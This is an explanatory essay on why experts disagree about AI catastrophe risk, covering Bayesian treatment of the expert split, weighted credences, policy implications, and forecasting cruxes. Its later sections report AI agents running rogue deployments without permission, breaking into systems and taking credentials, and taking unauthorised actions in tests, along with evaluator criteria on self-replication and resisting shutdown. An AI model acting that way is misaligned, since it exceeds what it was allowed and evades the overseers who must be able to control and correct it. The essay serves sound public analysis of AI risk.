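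Amodei has called for independent outside evaluation of AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave the BBC a start date, according to Mesazhi. More than 100 people who work in AI have signed a letter asking for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent" of the companies. Independence depends partly on who chooses the evaluators and who decides what they may publish. If the company can choose which results to publish, the problem of the 20 tests returns, so the company should agree beforehand to release a summary of all the results. Optimists and pessimists could also each choose one evaluator, which would make it harder for either side to dismiss an unwelcome report.

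Protected disclosure means that employees can report a danger to a regulator or the public without losing their jobs or facing a lawsuit. It would also make silence more reassuring. Suppose that after a failed test someone speaks up 60% of the time with protection and 5% of the time without it, and that nobody raises a false alarm. If nobody speaks up, the onlooker's credence that the model is dangerous should fall from 10% to about 6% with protection, but only to 9.7% without it. Optimists who believe the companies have nothing to hide therefore have a good reason to support protection too.

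These measures work best when the evidence is secret. Tacit skill has to be shown through tests like the 40 conversations, and long arguments have to reach readers who have time for them. If onlookers learned from audits that AI was advancing much faster than they had thought, many would probably raise their estimates, as LEAP's experts did when they assumed rapid progress.

Even with full disclosure, much of the dispute would remain. The two sides in the 2023 study mostly agreed about how capable AI would become by 2100 but disagreed about what would happen next. An auditor could confirm Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for making a superintelligence do what people intend. But nobody has built a superintelligence, so the company has no records of how one behaves or whether people can correct it in time.

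## What the split says about the size of the risk

People who can't judge the technical arguments or see the companies' records still know that the experts are divided. Some of them think the risk must be low, because a real danger would have convinced everybody by now. Others think it must be high, because a field this divided can't understand what it is building. Still others conclude only that nobody knows how large the risk is.

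Bayes' rule offers a way to test the claims that the risk is low or high. Call the world dangerous if an AI catastrophe will happen this century and safe if it won't. Then

odds of danger after learning of the split = odds before × P(split | dangerous) / P(split | safe).

The split among experts should raise an onlooker's estimate of the risk only if experts are more likely to be divided in a dangerous world than in a safe one.

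### Does division mark an immature field?

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the lack of consensus as a warning. They say that roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war could be a global catastrophe, while deep learning's three Turing Award winners are split two to one over the risk from AI. They conclude that AI research is at an early stage, like alchemy, because experts in a mature field don't disagree this much about how a machine will behave.

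Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a technology is usually safer while it is immature. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building an atomic bomb, because building one requires a detailed understanding of how it works. But AI companies can make their systems more powerful without understanding them. Yudkowsky and Soares ask us to imagine physicists who could do the same with nuclear bombs, and whose disagreement about whether the radiation would kill distant civilians would reassure nobody.

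Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that the split fits an immature field better than a mature one, not that it proves their case. Suppose an onlooker would have put the risk at 5% before hearing whether the experts agreed. The table shows how the split should change that estimate under three illustrative assumptions.

| Chance of a split in a dangerous world | Chance of a split in a safe world | Ratio | 5% becomes |
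|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 9.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 1 | 5% |
| 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 2.6% |

With a ratio of 2, the odds rise from 1:19 to 2:19, a probability of about 9.5%. That nearly doubles the probability, but the ratio would have to exceed 19 for the split alone to make a catastrophe more likely than not.

Even a ratio of 2 is probably too high for someone who already knows that the field is immature. Both camps largely accept that it is. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team, who published a scenario of very rapid AI progress in 2025, agree that nobody has solved alignment, even for present systems. An onlooker who has taken this into account shouldn't count it again because Hinton and LeCun disagree. He would also be counting twice if he had reached his 5% by averaging the experts' estimates, since the split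 already affected that average.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project also depends on the year chosen. Scott Alexander recalls on Astral Codex Ten that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. A survey of physicists at that time, in 1933, would hardly have found 100 out of 100 worried about nuclear war. Scientists have also called perpetual motion machines impossible, and they were right. Early disagreement about what a technology could do is common whether or not it later proves dangerous.

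Saeri and colleagues found some evidence that experts disagree most where data are missing. Experts in their Delphi study disagreed more about misalignment and the centralization of power, which have no historical base rates, than about risks with clear precedents, such as cybercrime. A lack of data would divide experts in a safe world too, so the ratio is probably closer to 1 than to 2.

### Would a real danger have produced agreement?

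People who infer that the risk is low rely on something like the last row of the table. They expect evidence of a real danger to accumulate until even the doubters accept it, so when experts are still divided after years of argument, they conclude that there may never have been much danger to find.

This argument is good only if the experts should have agreed by now. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) points out that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before they built a consensus through the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, and that reaching it took sustained effort. Someone who had inferred from their early disagreements that the climate was safe would have been wrong.

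The experts haven't agreed that AI is safe either. Optimists have had as much time to persuade pessimists as pessimists have had to persuade them, so the lack of agreement is evidence of low risk only if experts would recognise a real danger sooner than they would recognise safety. That is plausible, because one clear takeover attempt would convince many people, while no number of years without one would prove that a takeover is impossible. But the clearest evidence may not exist yet, because the most dangerous systems that pessimists imagine haven't been built.

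Optimists also point out that predictions of doom have a poor record. Smithsonian Magazine's *Ten Notable Apocalypses That Obviously Didn't Happen* recounts the German astrologer Johannes Stöffler's prediction of a great flood in 1524. More than a hundred pamphlets endorsed it, and a nobleman built a three-storey ark on the Rhine, but only a light rain fell on the predicted day. According to algon33's *The Doomers Were Right*, LeCun has compared the fear of AI to old fears about coffee.

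Alexander replies that people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. Anyone who looks for failed warnings will find some, however often warnings come true. To learn from the record, we would need to know what share of comparable warnings failed, and it is hard to say which warnings are comparable. Stöffler's mistake is good evidence against predicting floods from the positions of the planets, but Hinton's warning rests on different reasoning. Even Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which describes a common pattern in how fears of technological apocalypse spread, says we should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

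Some warnings don't come true because people act on them. Live Science's *Oops! 11 Failed Doomsday Predictions* lists the fear that computers would break down on 1 January 2000, when their clocks reached a year they couldn't handle. Programmers had spent years fixing the problem, so the quiet New Year doesn't show that the warning was baseless.

Pessimists also reply that nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. So anyone who looks back over past predictions of extinction will find that they all failed, even if some nearly came true.

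This reply applies only to extinction. Wars and plagues leave survivors who can record them, and Alexander notes that many predictions of mass death have come true. The record of such predictions is relevant to an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, since survivors could say who had predicted it.

Survival may be evidence about the size of a risk even when the risk is extinction. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. He could never have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. If humanity had faced a hundred independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone, its chance of surviving them all would have been about 1 in 38,000. So our survival is some evidence that past dangers were smaller than that, though philosophers disagree about how to reason in such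 cases. It is much weaker evidence about a kind of machine that nobody has built. The pessimists' reply weakens one reason for thinking the risk is low without giving any reason to think it is high.

### What follows from "nobody knows"?

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* quotes him as calling existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future". He concludes society should go ahead with AI. The investor Marc Andreessen goes further and dismisses the danger as unfounded speculation, partly because nobody can test it, according to *Why They Disagree* (2025).

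Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the inference that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that would not be a reason to relax. We also couldn't put the risk at 1% by listing a hundred things the aliens might do, only one of which kills us, because the possibilities needn't be equally likely.

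Alexander also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it a probability of 50%. But this number depends on how we divide up the question. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break it into four parts:

1. AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people arrives.
2. It takes over the important decisions.
3. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
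4. If its goals are good at first, they go wrong later and nobody can correct them.

Doom requires the first two and either the third or the fourth. If each has a 50% chance, the total is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 19%.

Someone who claims to know nothing gets 50% by asking one question and 19% by asking four, so ignorance alone doesn't give us a number.

Another approach is to give a range of probabilities for an AI catastrophe, which CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates with a die. If you know only that between one and four faces have a star, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Someone who wants a single number can instead ask how likely each camp is to be right.

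### Why the higher estimate dominates

Suppose the onlooker thinks there is a 10% chance that the pessimists in the 2023 study have judged the evidence correctly, and a 90% chance that the optimists have. The pessimists say 20% and the optimists 0.12%, so his own credence should be

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12% ≈ 2.1%.

This is a weighted version of the plain average. (The geometric mean of the odds, with the same weights, would give 0.2%.) The table shows the result for other weights.

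| Weight on the pessimists | Onlooker's credence | Share of it due to the pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.06% | 99% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 14% |

An onlooker who thinks the optimists are nine times as likely to be right as the pessimists still puts the risk at 2.1%, nearly 18 times the optimists' estimate of 0.12%. The optimists' figure is already so close to zero that lowering it to one in a billion would reduce the onlooker's estimate only to 2.0%. Halving the pessimists' figure would reduce it to 1.1%. To get below 0.24%, twice the optimists' estimate, the onlooker would have to be more than 99% sure that the optimists were right.

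The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after engineers warned against launching it in freezing weather. Price (2024) reports in *Big bang, low bar* that NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100 launches. Someone who treated the managers' target as their estimate and gave the engineers' figure only 10% weight would have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure. The shuttle programme eventually lost two of its 135 flights. This is a single case, though, and we remember it because the engineers were right.

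One objection is that anyone could now raise our credence by announcing an extreme number. If we gave every stranger a weight of 1%, one stranger who declared catastrophe certain would raise our credence by about a percentage point, and a dozen would raise it by about eleven.

Someone estimating the risk shouldn't give strangers' opinions a fixed weight before hearing their reasons. Anyone can easily announce that doom is certain, and people would do so even if AI were safe. If such announcements are equally common whether AI is safe or dangerous, hearing one shouldn't change the estimate.

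The same applies to the pessimists. Suppose they raised their estimate from 20% to 90% without giving a new reason. The onlooker might then cut the weight he gives them from 10% to 2%, and his credence would fall slightly, from 2.1% to 1.9%. The pessimists deserve some weight because people with relevant knowledge have given reasons that critics have examined and not clearly refuted. For the same reason, the optimists don't deserve extra weight just for giving a lower number.

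A stranger could also exaggerate the harm. Probabilities stop at 100%, but someone can always claim more lives are at stake, so even a tiny probability could seem to justify almost any demand. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* recommends that we be confident of a lower limit on the probability and an upper limit on the harm before such a calculation sways us. We should also look for other dangers that are just as serious by the same measure.

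Price answers that Pascal's mugging isn't a problem for AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. This argument is incomplete, since the onlooker has to use his own credence, not someone else's. But even if he gives the pessimists a weight of only 1%, his credence in a catastrophe is about 1 in 300, which is still much larger than the probabilities that make Pascal's mugging a problem.

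### Agreement about policy and its limits

People with very different estimates of the risk can support the same policy. Several optimists in the 2023 study, for example, considered a 1% risk high. If 1% is enough to justify a safeguard, that decision doesn't depend on whether the true risk is 1% or 25%.

Price argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. As a rough benchmark, he suggests commercial flying, which he says has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. The optimists' 0.12% is 12,000 times that rate. He therefore thinks people who want to set the danger aside should meet a much higher standard of proof than people who want to investigate it. His argument is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much we should give up to reduce the risk.

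The joint essay in Asterisk lists quite a few measures that both camps support. They want AI developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate the systems, and the law to protect whistleblowers better. They also want governments to employ people who can follow the technology, and they oppose letting current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Most of these measures would also help with ordinary accidents and cyberattacks, so even someone who sees no chance of AI causing human extinction could support them.

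The camps are more likely to disagree about measures that require larger sacrifices. Suppose a measure would reduce the risk by a tenth but sacrifice 0.1% of the value a catastrophe would destroy. It is worth adopting if the risk is above 1%. The pessimists at 20% should accept it, and the optimists at 0.12% should reject it unless it has other benefits. The onlooker should accept it if he gives the pessimists a weight of 10%, and reject it if he gives them 1%. If the sacrifice were a hundredth as large, the threshold would fall to 0.01%, and all of them should accept the measure.

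*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to delay superintelligence, a much more demanding measure than audits. It claims a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. But in one survey it cites, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, and the other 62% gave a lower chance. A risk below 10% could still justify audits, but it is a weaker basis for a treaty that would also delay any good a superintelligence might do.

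In Growiec and Prettner's economic model, even a low risk of extinction would justify large spending on AI safety. If nobody could reduce the risk to zero, a government acting for all of humanity might prefer not to develop AI that can fully replace human labour. They get the opposite result only if they assume that extra consumption keeps making people better off without limit, and even then paying a lot to reduce the risk is worthwhile. Someone who accepted their model could therefore support a halt without sharing the pessimists' 20% estimate.

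But a halt has drawbacks that such a model can leave out. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, objects that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and give the state more power because of a risk that is far from certain. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, then restricting it to prevent a catastrophe would not be justified, however likely we think one is.

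The camps also disagree about which safeguards will keep working. *AI 2027* expects controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so it treats solving alignment as extremely important. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those other controls. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that governments can label some risks "speculative" and give them a lower priority. Two people could therefore agree that the risk is 2% and still disagree about a halt, because one thinks it would give people time to solve alignment and the other thinks it would mainly concentrate power.

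## Which events could narrow the gap

New evidence might bring the two sides' estimates closer together even though argument has not. The optimists and pessimists in the 2023 study spent much of their time looking for cruxes, and Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising ones into 37 forecasting questions. All but one will have an answer by the end of 2030. The exception, whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a year, runs to 2070.

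A good crux must be able to change someone's estimate and have a reasonable chance of happening. An AI that killed 100,000 people would alarm most optimists, but those who think such an event is practically impossible don't expect to learn much by waiting for it. Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures that account for both conditions.

### What an answer is worth to one person

The value of information is how much an answer is expected to change one person's credence. Let U be an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, C the event that might be a crux, and ¬C the case where C doesn't happen. The measure uses a standard way of comparing an updated credence p with an earlier credence q:

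KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is how much someone with credence p would expect to lose, under the logarithmic scoring rule, by reporting q instead. The value of information is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(¬C) × KL(P(U | ¬C), P(U)).

Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. She would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent because their probability-weighted average equals her current estimate: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

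An optimist who puts the risk at 1% gives a different crux a 20% chance of happening. He would raise his estimate to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't, which is consistent with his current estimate because 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%. Using base-10 logarithms, the crux's value of information is 0.0127 for the pessimist and 0.0023 for the optimist.

The optimist's figure is smaller partly because he has less uncertainty to resolve. Learning whether the catastrophe happens would provide the most information possible, worth 0.244 to her and 0.024 to him. So her crux provides about 5% of the information she could get, and his about 9.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues chose these examples to match the best question for a typical member of each group.

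Most of the optimists put the risk well below 1%, which limits how much they can expect their estimates to change. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to any event that would raise his estimate to 1% or more, because the probability-weighted average of his possible later estimates would then be higher than 0.1%.

### What an answer does to the gap

The value of discrimination is how much an answer is expected to change the disagreement between two people. If their credences are a and b, their disagreement is

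D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a),

and the value of discrimination is

VOD = D now − [w × D if C happens + (1 − w) × D if C doesn't happen].

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. On average, the two should end up closer together if the result is positive and further apart if it is negative.

In an example from the study's appendix, Alice is 99% sure that AGI is coming and Bob is 99% sure that it isn't. Alice puts the risk of doom at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%, which makes their disagreement 1.28. If AGI arrived, Bob would move to 60% and the disagreement would fall to zero. If it didn't, Bob would drop to 0.4%, Alice would stay at 60%, and the disagreement would rise to 1.53. A compromise between their forecasts gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, so they should expect to lose about 40% of their disagreement.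 No real crux in the study came close to that reduction.

### The best shared crux

The best question on this measure was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. Of the 121 possible pairs of an optimist and a pessimist, 49 would have their disagreement reduced most by this question.

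Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the typical result with an optimist they call Blake and a pessimist they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Evaluators don't find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which makes the compromise weight about 22%. Their expected disagreement, measured on a logarithmic scale, falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the original gap of 22.7 points and get 21.48 points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, so the best shared crux should narrow the gap by only about one point.

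Even that small gain depends on whose probabilities one uses. With Yael's 31.5% chance that evaluators find something, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7 points, the same as now, so Yael should expect no narrowing. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points. Blake expects some narrowing only because he thinks evaluators will probably find nothing and Yael will then become less worried.

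For other pairs, a positive finding would matter more. If evaluators found the capabilities, the median optimist would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Some pessimists would be slightly reassured, because the result would show that evaluators could catch the danger in time.

If each new crux removed 5.35% of the remaining disagreement, halving the disagreement would take 13 cruxes. Better questions may exist, though. In a related project, the Forecasting Research Institute used interviews with experts to write questions about AI. Eight superforecasters' answers implied that the institute's questions resolving in 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative about extinction as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that the questions people usually argue about are not the most useful ones.

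The 2023 study had a similar result. Six of its questions had no value of information for the median member of either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release.

### Why the two sides watch for different things

The table gives each group's median estimates of the chance that an event happens by 2030 and of the risk of existential catastrophe if it does.

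| Event by 2030 | Pessimists: chance | Pessimists: risk if it happens | Optimists: chance | Optimists: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the pessimists confirm a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
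| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| Evaluators find the three dangerous capabilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |

A solution to alignment would remove nearly all of the pessimists' worry, because they already expect very capable AI and their main question is whether anyone can make it safe. It would not change the median optimist's estimate, because he doesn't expect AI to seek power and doubts that it could kill everyone if it did. He would learn more from signs that AI does seek power, or that the means to kill everyone will exist.

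For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, presumably because the answer would reflect much other news. But researchers can't tell from the question which evidence to look for.

The question about alignment researchers was even expected to widen the gap between the groups. Riley, a pessimist who put the risk at 30%, would move to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, an optimist, would stay at one in a billion either way. Claire thought the researchers were very unlikely to change their minds, which lowered the compromise weight on that outcome to about 5%, so the measure mostly reflected the case where Riley becomes more worried.

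These answers are rough. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on four of them, including two they had already answered quickly. One of those two asked about AI causing two disasters, the second larger than the first. In the quick version, the median pessimist would have raised their estimate of the risk to 37% if this happened, compared with 17% in the longer version. With 11 people in each group, only a few of the rankings were clearly more than chance.

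### Has the evaluator question been answered?

The question's written criteria are demanding. A model must be able to make detailed, workable plans to copy itself without human help, gather the resources it needs, and resist attempts to shut it down outside a controlled environment. An evaluator has to show this in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it, and decides by its own standards what counts as effective. The shutdown criterion is the vaguest, since it could mean surviving a routine attempt to switch off one copy or a determined effort by a company.

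METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addresses a closely related question. It examines whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes METR's judgement that such a deployment would not have withstood a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. These models therefore did not meet the third criterion on its stricter reading.

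METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and events since then have made a positive answer look more likely. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been breaking into other systems for two months before anyone realised, and had gained access to computers and credentials inside OpenAI. This suggests some ability to acquire resources and avoid notice. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports that agents in a separate UK government test took unauthorised action against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. The testers contained that incident within about an hour of discovering it, so it is poor evidence that AI can resist a shutdown.

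No evaluator appears to have announced by October 2026 that a model meets all three criteria, so the question seems to be open. But the median optimist's original 1% now looks much too low. Suppose the chance of a positive answer by 2030 is 50%. An optimist who would put the risk at 1% after a positive answer and 0.1% after a negative one should then already be at 0.55%. A pessimist who would be at 25% or 22.8% should be at 23.9%. The ratio between them falls from about 250 to 43, while the gap in points hardly changes, from 24.9 to 23.3. (These figures combine group medians, so they may not describe any actual pair.)

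From the start, pessimists gave a positive answer to the evaluator question a higher chance than optimists did. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the value of information for optimists using the pessimists' estimate, the question became about 120 times as valuable to the median optimist and rose from eighth to second on the optimists' list.

If the answer is still negative in 2030, it shouldn't reassure pessimists much unless evaluators had enough access to find a positive one. METR says companies could leave its 2026 exercise silently and could redact or anonymise information about themselves. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI limited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack to the week of the attack and let the investigators into its offices for only a few days. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*,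 METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models involved and their training data.

### Who has changed their mind?

The best evidence of recent changes comes from asking the same people the same question twice. In mid-2025 and in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is the technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups shrank by about half because the superforecasters' average rose more.

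They were becoming more impressed by AI, but their median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 hardly rose between 2022 and 2026. Both surveys in 2026 took place before the Hugging Face attack, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

Prominent people rarely publish comparable estimates before and after an event, so changes in their views are harder to track. LeCun was still calling an AI takeover science fiction in October 2026. Aidan Clark of OpenAI voiced new doubts about the pace of AI that September, but he gave no probability, so this is more a sign of unease than a change of sides.

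### What 2030 will settle

Many of the questions from the 2022 tournament will also resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists several about AI and the economy, including the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of US output from software and information services. Others cover global temperature, clean energy, public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons.

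One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he says so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence. The result also depends on how Bostrom uses the term "AGI", whose meaning is disputed.

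Even a result that strongly favoured one group might be weak evidence about the risk by 2100. The onlooker from the earlier example gives the pessimists a weight of 10% and so puts the risk at 2.1%. Suppose something happens that the pessimists had thought 9% likely and the optimists 1%. He should now give the two sides equal weight, raising his estimate to about 10%, only if he is certain that whoever is right about this event is also right about catastrophe.

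He has little reason to be so certain, because the tournament's results so far show no clear relationship between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. Suppose he thinks there is only a one in five chance that short-run and long-run judgement are connected, and that if they aren't, the event was 5% likely whichever side is right about catastrophe. The event then favours the pessimists by only about 1.4 to one, and his estimate rises to 2.8%.

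The 2030 results could also provide evidence about AI itself, regardless of who predicted them. If evaluators find that models can survive a determined attempt to shut them down, that weakens the optimists' case that people will stay in control. An onlooker could raise his estimate of the risk because of that finding alone, even if the pessimists' other predictions had all been wrong.
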